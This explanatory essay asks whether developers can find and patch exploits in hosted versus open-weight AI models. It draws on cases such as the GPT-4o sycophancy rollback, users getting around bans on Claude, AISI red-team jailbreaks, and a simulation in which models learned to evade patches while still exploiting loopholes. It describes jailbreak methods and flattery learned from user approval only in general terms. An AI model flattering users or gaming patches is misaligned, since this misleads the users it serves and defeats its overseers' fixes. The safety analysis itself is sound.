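# Open Weights, Fine-Tuning and the Ability to Patch Exploits in AI Models

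## The claim that developers can correct AI where evolution could not correct us

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes each input using billions of stored numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a vast number of examples, adjusting them each time to bring the output closer to the one the developer wants. Many developers then host the finished model on their own servers, and users reach it over the internet without holding the weights. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight even if the training data and code are not public. People who download a model can run it offline. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose and so changing the weights.

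In a long-running argument about AI safety, pessimists often compare training with biological evolution, which gave humans appetites that served their ancestors well but that modern products now exploit. Optimists reply that evolution had no equivalent of a developer, who can notice that people are exploiting a model and correct it. This reply seems reasonable for a model on its developer's servers, but much less so for a copy on someone else's computer. How much weaker it is in that case depends on what exactly evolution failed to do.

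### Proxies and supernormal stimuli

The usual example is sugar. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a fair sign of ripe fruit or honey, and so of scarce energy. People who sought it out tended to leave more descendants, who inherited a liking for sweetness rather than a wish to have descendants or even to eat enough. The liking is a proxy, meaning something a system learns to pursue or respond to in place of the result it was selected or trained to produce. While most sweet things were fruit, the liking usually led people to food that helped them survive and reproduce. Refined sugar weakened that link, and sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, weakened it further.

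The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the same weakness famous in birds with experiments on supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated versions of the signals an animal naturally responds to. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of how a jellyfish lures fish, recounts the experiments. Herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong color. No real beak or egg had ever been so extreme, so natural selection had not weeded out these preferences.

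Exploitation of this kind is older than marketing. Juvenile rockfish went for the jellyfish's fluorescent lures with a vigor that fits the supernormal pattern, and the jellyfish presumably acquired those lures through slow selection. A food company can do the equivalent far faster by trying a dozen recipes on tasters, keeping the one that people eat most of, and starting again from there. The company need not know any biology or mean any harm. It needs only a measure of success, such as sales, that rises when a product triggers the drive, whether or not the product serves the drive's original purpose.

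### How fast selection can answer

Selection could in principle close the gap. If people with a weaker craving for sugar raised more children, the gene variants that weaken the craving would spread. But this would happen slowly, as a simple model illustrates.

Suppose that in each generation, carriers of a variant leave 5% more copies of it than other people leave of the alternative. If *p* is the variant's share of the population, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of about e^0.05 per generation. For the share to rise from 1% to 50%, the odds have to grow 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1. That takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92, generations, which is about 2,300 years at 25 years per generation.

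This is an illustration, not a measurement of any gene for appetite, and an advantage of 5% is generous. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) tracked gene variants through the remains of 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East. One variant in the immune gene *HLA-DQB1* rose from roughly 0% to roughly 20% of the population in the last 4,000 years. They estimate its advantage at 4.4% over two 29-year generations, or about 2.2% per generation, compared with the 5% above. At that rate, rising from 1% to 50% would take around 6,000 years. This variant is one of the strong cases, and the median variant they judged to be under selection had an advantage of only 0.86% over two generations, so the same rise would take about 31,000 years.

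The immune variant also shows that selection can favor genes with harmful side effects. It is the major genetic risk factor for celiac disease, and people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to the disease or to gluten sensitivity. Its benefit, probably protection against a pathogen, outweighed that harm.

Diet has left genetic traces too. Akbari and colleagues combined many small genetic effects into a score that predicts body fat in people today, and found that this score fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. A tendency to store fat may have helped hunter-gatherers through lean times and become a burden once people farmed. The researchers caution that the score comes from industrialized societies and may have been linked to some other trait in the past. Even if it predicted body fat throughout, the correction amounts to a hundredth of a standard deviation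 per century. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread faster. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)*, it was rare or absent in most of Neolithic Europe and had reached 72% in medieval Germany. That still took up to 4,000 years, while a soft-drink company can change its recipe in a season. Much of the harm from a bad diet also comes after people have had their children, when selection has little effect.

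### The same weakness in a trained model

Like evolution, training produces proxies. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon by showing it many such requests paired with refusals. The weights will come to encode a rule that fits those examples. The rule might approximate "this would help someone do harm", or it might depend more on certain words and a certain tone. Nobody wrote it down, and it is hard to read off the weights. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. He thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it does not answer "banana".

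Users can find an exploit, a repeatable way to make a model do what its developer trained it not to do, without knowing why it works. They can recast a request as fiction, or split it into innocent-looking parts, and keep trying until something succeeds. Exploits that work through the input alone are commonly called jailbreaks. One early example, a prompt known as "Do Anything Now", had gone through eleven versions by 2023 as users revised it to keep up with the developer's changes. Other AI systems can also search for exploits by producing and scoring candidate prompts in bulk. Attackers who have the weights of a similar model can calculate which changes to an input push that model's output where they want it, then try the altered input on their real target.

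Both cases involve a searcher and a proxy, but the search is faster with AI models than it was with sugar. The cases differ in two other ways. A soft-drink company cannot rewrite its customers' genes, whereas someone who downloads a model can fine-tune away the disposition that stands in their way, which makes the open-weight case worse than the human one. Optimists rely on the second difference, which is that a model has a developer who can deliberately try to correct it, with tools, over days or weeks.

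### Four things the reply needs

For that developer to succeed where selection failed, four things have to be true:

1. The developer sees the exploit.
2. The developer can make a fix.
3. The developer can get the fix into the copies that people are using.
4. The developer can do all this before much harm is done.

Natural selection is bad at correcting flaws. It responds to a problem only through births and deaths, it depends on a useful variant arising, and it is slow. It also never updates a living body, a limitation that discussions of the analogy tend to omit. Everyone keeps the genome they were born with, and a better variant spreads through the population only by inheritance.

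The objection from open weights is that publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to see exploits and deliver fixes. The developer can't automatically see what happens on other people's machines, and a downloaded copy keeps its original weights until whoever runs it changes them. This puts the developer partly back in evolution's position when it comes to delivering fixes. The developer can still make fixes largely as before, since it still has the weights and the training equipment. Publishing the weights does slow correction indirectly, because a fix has no effect on a downloaded copy until someone installs it.

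The reply can still hold for open models, since people running copies may report attacks and install updates. But the developer needs their cooperation for both, whereas it can monitor a hosted model for attacks and update it on its own.

### What optimists have claimed

The best-known recent list of differences between evolution and AI development comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Part of their case is that nobody looking at the process of evolution could have predicted sucralose or birth control, and that what an AI ends up caring about will be similarly hard to predict from its training. MacAskill accepts the analogy as a way to give a layperson the gist of how training works. As a guide to how hard the problem is, he thinks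 it is bad. Evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximize their reproductive fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, while developers will be trying to do the equivalent. And they can do several things that evolution could not:

- They can watch the AI's behavior in a very wide range of environments, some of them chosen specifically to trip it up.
- They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, where evolution could only pick among randomly varying genomes.
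- They can use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what is going on inside a model.
- They can train away from minds with a general desire to replicate or gain power, a desire that evolution rewarded heavily.

A developer can do everything on MacAskill's list before release. A company that plans to publish its weights can therefore test, train and inspect a model as thoroughly as one that plans to host it, if it is willing to spend the time. For the same reason, the list doesn't support the idea that developers can fix a model after release. MacAskill was also writing about what a very capable AI would come to pursue, not about strangers tricking a chatbot, although the same testing helps with both.

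Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are the other optimists people tend to cite here. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In the passages Byrnes quotes, they say that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI, including in simulated environments, and reset its memory after each one so that it never adapts to them. They also write, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Belrose later explained that this means developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry by changing its weights. Parents and teachers have nothing comparable. But this argument, too, is about what people can do to a model in their possession, and it doesn't address whether they can patch it after release.

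Byrnes agrees that anyone who trains a language model can view and adjust all of its weights, and that nobody can do this to even a mouse's brain. But when a model is open, everyone who downloads the weights gets the same access, including people who want the model to misbehave.

One of Byrnes's objections also applies to open models, though he made it about a different kind of system. He expects future AI to resemble the brain and to keep learning as it works. Its weights would then change after the developer's experiments were over, so the results would be open to question. A fine-tuned copy of an open model already has this problem, since its weights are no longer the ones the developer tested. Belrose replied that developers can include the later learning in their experiments. For an open model, the developer would have to fine-tune it before release in the ways an attacker might. This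 is a good but partial answer, because the developer has to guess what strangers will do.

Pope, writing alone in 2023, came closer to addressing what happens after release. He described jailbreaks as a back-and-forth in which developers keep fine-tuning their models to resist users, and users keep finding new prompts. He observed that a model typically behaves according to whichever method of control was applied most recently. Pope took this as evidence that models are controllable, but by different people at different times. That seems right, and it also explains the problem with open weights. A developer can keep responding to new exploits in a model it hosts, but it can't update a copy someone has downloaded, so whoever runs that copy has final control over it.

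OpenAI has said outright that correction after release is part of its safety plan. For years it has defended this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing a system in steps, learning from real use, and improving the safeguards along the way. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 through an online interface. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. It detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not foreseen or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs early on to hinder long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little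 effect on violations.

This record supports the observe-and-patch reply because it shows the approach working, but only for models offered through hosted access. The company noted in a footnote that the lessons are most relevant to others who deploy models in the same way, though it expected some of the discussion to be useful to people considering open release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states the principle most clearly. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers must combine testing before deployment with close monitoring of the model in use, safeguards that can intervene, and a way to suspend the model or return to an earlier version. The model was in limited use inside OpenAI, where the company had about as much control as a developer can have. All of these measures except the testing assume that the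 developer can reach the running model. OpenAI seems aware of what changes when it cannot. Its undated statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, advises developers to consider, before they share the weights of increasingly capable models, the feasible ways a malicious party could modify them, including fine-tuning.

### Flaws that full access may not reveal

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer who has the model can find and fix its flaws. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, disputes this in his reply to MacAskill. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as using evolution only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. In his reading, their pessimism comes from the further premises that some of these complications are hard to spot and some are hard to patch. The worst of them may appear in behavior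 only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, reflected on and corrected itself, or built new AIs.

Gillen sorts MacAskill's list into ways to detect complications (varied testing and interpretability) and ways to patch them (detailed shaping and training away from power-seeking). The dispute is over whether these methods work well enough. Gillen thinks the strange behavior of existing language models shows that current techniques do not.

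One critic replied that few readers would take the book's argument the way Gillen does, and that it barely covers what happens once people examine a model, adjust it and examine it again. The second complaint has some force, because optimists are proposing that cycle. Gillen responded that the outcome follows if odd goals are hard to recognize from behavior and if fixes for them often fail to generalize. Both conditions are empirical claims. OpenAI partly concedes the first, at least for tests before deployment, when it says that no fixed set of tests anticipates every behavior. That remark doesn't settle whether monitoring during use catches the rest.

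Soares makes a related objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, his reply to Pope and Belrose. He argues that "you die if you get it wrong", with no chance to mark the answer as bad, retrain and try again. If an error is fatal, it makes no difference where the weights are. Most exploits that developers deal with, however, such as spam campaigns or leaked malware recipes, do harm, sometimes serious harm, but leave time to prevent the next one. The observe-and-patch reply is strongest for this large middle range of damage, where the location of the weights matters a good deal.

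Gillen's doubts apply to both hosted and open models, but the consequences are more serious for open ones. If developers could find every important flaw before release, publishing the weights would do little to reduce safety, because no important flaws would be left to correct. The more often flaws are found after release, the more a developer needs some way to act on a model already in use. A company that hosts its model controls the copies, so it can shut the model off or restore the previous version even if it doesn't understand the model's behavior.

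## How exploits are found and fixed in a model the developer hosts

The developer of a hosted model can read a request and its answer, refuse the request, or change the model before the next request arrives. The argument that developers can observe and patch exploits is therefore strongest for hosted models, which makes them the natural standard for judging open models. Since 2025, developers have shown that they can fix a hosted model within days or weeks, but they have had less success making the fixes last.

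### From a logged request to a fix for every user

The cycle begins with the developer keeping logs of prompts, answers and details of the accounts involved for some period, so that an investigator who becomes suspicious can review them.

People could never read all of this, so software sorts it first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. While the two more capable versions write an answer, small programs called activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they find one, the system pauses the answer and a separate check decides whether to block it. Other software looks for patterns across conversations, because some misuse seems innocent one message at a time. In April 2026 an app studio was using Anthropic's model Claude to run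 more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), no single exchange would have revealed the deception.

Human reviewers handle the cases that need judgment, deciding whether a flagged account belongs to a student, a security tester or a criminal, and whether the problem lies with one user or with the model. Outsiders also report flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a "red team" that attacks models' safeguards and shares the results with the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," the team's leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

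The developer then picks a fix and tests it. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tries the attack again. It also used over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. The tests have to cover ordinary use too, since a change that blocks an attack may also block legitimate requests. When the new version passes, the company switches its servers to it, and every user gets the fix without installing anything.

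### Quick fixes and deep ones

Developers can fix an exploit in several ways, but the quick fixes tend to leave the model's underlying flaw in place. The times below are rough, though those for changed instructions, filters and older versions fit the cases described later in this section.

| Fix | Time to take effect | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Minutes after the decision | One user's access | The user can open another account |
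| Changed instructions | Hours | The standing text the model reads before each conversation | The weights keep the flaw |
| Return to an older version | About a day | The weights, back to an earlier state | The older version may have the same flaw |
| Input or output filter | Days to weeks | What reaches the model or leaves it | It blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The weights | It can disturb other behavior |

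Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier edition of the page listed 1.45 million for the previous six months. The figures cover all types of violations, and the increase could come from more abuse, better detection or both.

Retraining is the most fundamental fix because it can change what the model is disposed to do, but it doesn't improve everything at once. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, which measures the model without its filters, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models. Between the same two models, the share of harmless biology requests handled without needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI had moved the line between severe and harmless requests, and it relied on its other safeguards to catch what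 the model now let through.

### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one correction. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions.

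Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On April 29 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). Neowin put the number of active users at 500 million. About five days passed between the first user receiving the update and the return of the old version.

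OpenAI had changed the model's training in several ways, including by rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, a proxy for answer quality. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. People like praise, so a model that learns from their approval will tend to flatter them whether or not it does them any good.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since said it will add one and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. The observation that led OpenAI to act came from real use after release, as we would expect if the observe-and-patch reply is right.

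Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use the episode in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show what the developer of a hosted model can do. They contrast it with the release of another OpenAI model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed.

Still, this was an easy case, because the flaw affected everyone and users complained about it in public. People who extract forbidden advice from a model have no reason to complain. OpenAI also had a better version to go back to, whereas a jailbreak may work just as well on the previous model. Going back did not settle the underlying difficulty. Goldman (2025) wrote at the time that the episode raised new questions about whether AI can be helpful without telling users what they want to hear.

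### Biological research on Claude

Misuse is harder to detect when users hide what they are doing. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, described the researchers as working scientists, and did not assert that they intended harm. Much of this work is "dual use", meaning the same results could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

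In the first case, which began in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and resist immunity. The filter had stopped every related exchange, but the applicants planned to do the research at a military institute, and research of this kind in that setting worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further. They found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

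By the end of the month, Anthropic had banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the service, and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator was back within days. The scientists kept accessing Claude through partner services that store no records. Their chikungunya research advanced, and Claude helped edit the written results. Anthropic was still banning accounts from the same cluster when it published its findings.

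The other cases show how much depends on what a filter is for:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models kept this work to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical.
- Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
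- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts designing new molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases as well. It banned the two toxin researchers in May 2026 under its rule against using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to apply than a judgment about their science. It also used its findings to update its filters, enforcement and threat intelligence, though it describes those changes only in general terms. It concluded that a filter can't reliably distinguish good intent from bad in highly technical work, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for users it has checked.

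These are only the cases Anthropic caught, and nobody outside the company can say how many it missed. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The record gives mixed support to the observe-and-patch reply. The filters worked in the areas Anthropic had targeted, and investigators used logs to trace one blocked request to a whole network, but the bans caused only a short delay.

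No fix can undo help that a user has already received. The disclosure also describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

### How quickly fixes arrive and how long they hold

A developer can withdraw a hosted model almost at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that they went offline worldwide within hours.

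The repair took longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter by June 30 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored users' access to Fable 5 on July 1. The flaw seems to have been minor. The technique led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much control a developer has over a model it hosts than of a danger averted.

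It is harder to say how long a repaired safeguard lasts, because published figures mostly measure a related quantity, the time experts need to break one. In AISI's tests, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN (2025). Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some attack.

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how effective the final version was. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the system card by the security vendor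 Penligent.

Protection is also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red-team work, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in a few kinds of misuse. So a developer can make a model much harder to break, at least for attackers less skilled than AISI's, but it has to choose which kinds of misuse to focus on.

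Five or six hours is less time than any developer in these examples took to produce a repair. A repair is still useful, since most attackers lack AISI's skill and each new attack takes effort, but a hosted safeguard needs constant upkeep.

### Why patches tend to be narrow

Some critics think developers will never finish patching exploits under current methods. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that developers patch the particular attack they have seen and leave many similar ones open. They compare this to memory errors in older programming languages, which programmers fixed one by one for decades while attackers kept finding more. Where that problem did end, it ended because programmers switched to languages that rule out such errors.

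They give two main reasons to expect the same with language models. First, attacks take less effort than defenses, since almost anyone can write a new prompt, while a defense takes research and further training. Second, a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous input, with no firm boundary between them, so users can always try to pass off their own words as the developer's. Williams-King and colleagues report that one simple phrase overrode the standing instructions of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI then addressed it with a defense that ranks instructions by their source, though other jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion between sources. The problem was public knowledge for most of that time, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the models but lacked a good fix.

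*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some indirect support from a simulation. Researchers trained models to find loopholes in simulated rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and patched the loopholes as the models found them. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds. Many patches banned the visible wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the models learned to comply with the patch's wording while still using the same mechanism. The experiment tested social rules rather than chatbot filters, but a filter trained on examples of one attack could easily fail in the same way.

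The best answer to this criticism is that developers may not need to close every gap. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the effort required rises steeply if the attacker needs a fresh jailbreak for each one. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and each request has a 90% chance of getting past the filters. The chance of finishing without a block is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker who retries after each block would finish after about 56 requests on average, but the filters would block five or six of them. On a hosted model, each block gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

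This reasoning holds for narrow jailbreaks but not for universal ones, which get every step through with the same trick. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes a similar distinction, expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It says complete robustness is probably impossible and hopes that it and its partners will find the major jailbreaks first. At the end of June 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

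### What monitoring misses and filters get wrong

All of this depends on someone noticing the exploit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, catalogues monitoring problems that practitioners raised. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

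Several of the problems apply directly to hosted models. Developers, hosting companies and the businesses that build products on a model each hold only part of the information. Human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and volume of use. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Companies also lack a central place to report incidents and may be unable to share logs that contain personal data or that they have promised to keep private for business customers.

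Even when a company catches misuse, it can take a long time to do so. In one of the criminal cases in Anthropic's disclosure, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to target more organizations. Outside researchers could shorten such delays, at least for flaws in the safeguards, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Anthropic opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model.

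Privacy is the hardest of these problems to solve, because customers have good reasons to want it. Some pay for "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts and answers. Filters can still act on each request as it comes in, but investigators can't look back through past requests for a pattern of misuse. Anthropic says in its September disclosure that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires some data retention. Yet it offers eligible customers Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system is ready, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. The new system will keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic says it will fully protect privacy and be state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. If it works, it would remove much of the conflict between protecting privacy and investigating misuse.

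Filters also block legitimate users, including people trying to defend their own systems. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The filter it added in June flagged even more ordinary coding work. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

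Developers can also correct false alarms centrally. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, about two months after the model's launch, describes an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The diverted requests had included questions about lab results and symptoms. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it had decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them.

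## Sorting releases by what the developer can still see and change

GitLab sells an AI coding assistant that can run on Google's Gemini or Gemma 4 models. Gemini runs on Google's servers, and GitLab (2026) promises that new Gemini models will reach the assistant as Google ships them. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model that customers run themselves, so every request and response stays inside their own systems. Google can fix an exploit in Gemini for all these customers at once, but a fix to Gemma 4 helps only those who install it.

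People usually call the first arrangement closed and the second open. Those labels describe who may hold the weights, but the observe-and-patch reply depends on whether the developer can see how people use a given copy and whether it can change that copy without its users' consent.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the two labels with six levels of access, from fully closed through hosted and downloadable to fully open. The scale captures much of what matters here, but it ranks releases by how much access the developer gives others. It therefore has no obvious place for a Gemini model on an isolated server in a defense ministry, since Google can't monitor or update the model even though the public can't download its weights.

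In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to where a model runs. They say one advantage of local hosting is that the user keeps the same version without depending on anyone outside. This helps a hospital that has tested one version and doesn't want it to change overnight, but it also means that fixes don't arrive automatically.

The table applies the two questions to the main arrangements, with a current product for each.

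| Arrangement | Current example | Can the developer see use? | Can the developer change the copy without the user's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Gemini 3.5 Flash on Google's servers | Yes, within its privacy promises | Yes |
| Hosted model that customers fine-tune | Gemini tuned on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Yes, within its privacy promises | Partly: it can filter or withdraw the model, but a repair to the original weights doesn't carry over |
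| Closed weights on a customer's isolated servers | Gemini 3.5 Flash on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | No, unless the customer reports it | No, unless Google's own staff operate the site |
| Closed weights on a device | Gemini Nano on Android phones | Very little | Usually, once the device is online |
| Open weights served by a third-party host | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock | No, but the host can | No, but the host can |
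| Open weights run by the user | Gemma 4 on a GitLab customer's own machines | No | No |

Fine-tuning reduces the developer's control over a model even when the model never leaves its servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use the developer's own fine-tuning service to override a model's safeguards. If the developer later repairs the original model, customers have to repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired version to benefit.

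When a third party hosts a model, the host, rather than the developer, can observe its use and patch it. Amazon can filter requests to gpt-oss-120b or replace the model, much as OpenAI can with the models it hosts. But Amazon didn't train the model, and a user it bans can download the same weights and keep using them. A customer who rents bare machines from a cloud company loads and runs the weights themselves, so this arrangement belongs in the last row, although the cloud company can still close the account.

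A model can also move down the table without its developer's agreement. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days. Once people have downloaded copies of the weights, no developer can move the model back up the table.

### How an update reaches an isolated server

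Armies, intelligence services and some regulated businesses want capable closed models but can't let their data leave the premises. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped for such customers, racks of computers that run its cloud software with no connection to Google or the internet. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on it by the end of October 2026. The racks also support open models, including Gemma and Mistral.

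Software for such a site has to be carried in by hand. Someone downloads it on a machine with internet access, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and uploads it at the isolated site. The staff then compute a checksum, a short string derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the one Google supplied. A mismatch would mean the file had changed on the way. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists these requirements for the first installation, and later releases also have to be carried in.

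The site's operators then apply the release during a maintenance window, which the customer's administrators have to provide. The operators may work for Google, the customer or a partner. In India, the telecom company Bharti Airtel manages deployments on site with its own teams, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*.

Google sets deadlines for installing updates, but they differ between documents. Under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators must apply a patch as soon as possible and a new feature or minor version within 60 days of publication, or 120 at the latest. They can skip patches to catch up but must install every minor version, so a site that has fallen behind may need several upgrades before it gets the fix it needs. Support for each version lasts a year from the day Google publishes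 it, however late the customer installs it. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* are stricter, requiring customers who have not bought the version that Google operates to download and install each release within 30 days of being told about it.

These duties are contractual, and Google has limited means to enforce them. It may suspend a customer's use of its models for breaking the security rules, but a suspension notice doesn't stop a machine that Google can't reach. Google also can't easily find out what is happening on that machine. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a gateway that logs every call to a model. These logs would help an investigator a great deal, but on a disconnected site they stay with the customer. The contract requires customers to report unauthorized access to the software and models promptly, but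 it is less clear that this covers an employee who jailbreaks a model they are allowed to use. If the customer has fine-tuned Gemini, Google needs the customer's authorization to access the tuned version, even after the contract ends.

While it waits, the customer can still close an employee's account, change the model's standing instructions or switch the service off, all without Google's help.

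A developer may still be able to reach a model that runs on a customer's premises. Google also sells Gemini on connected servers, where the model runs inside protected virtual machines and Google Cloud requires a "heartbeat", a continuing exchange over the internet that checks the integrity of the software. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A connected server could therefore hold a similar Gemini model to a server that may never contact Google, yet fall at the opposite end of the table.

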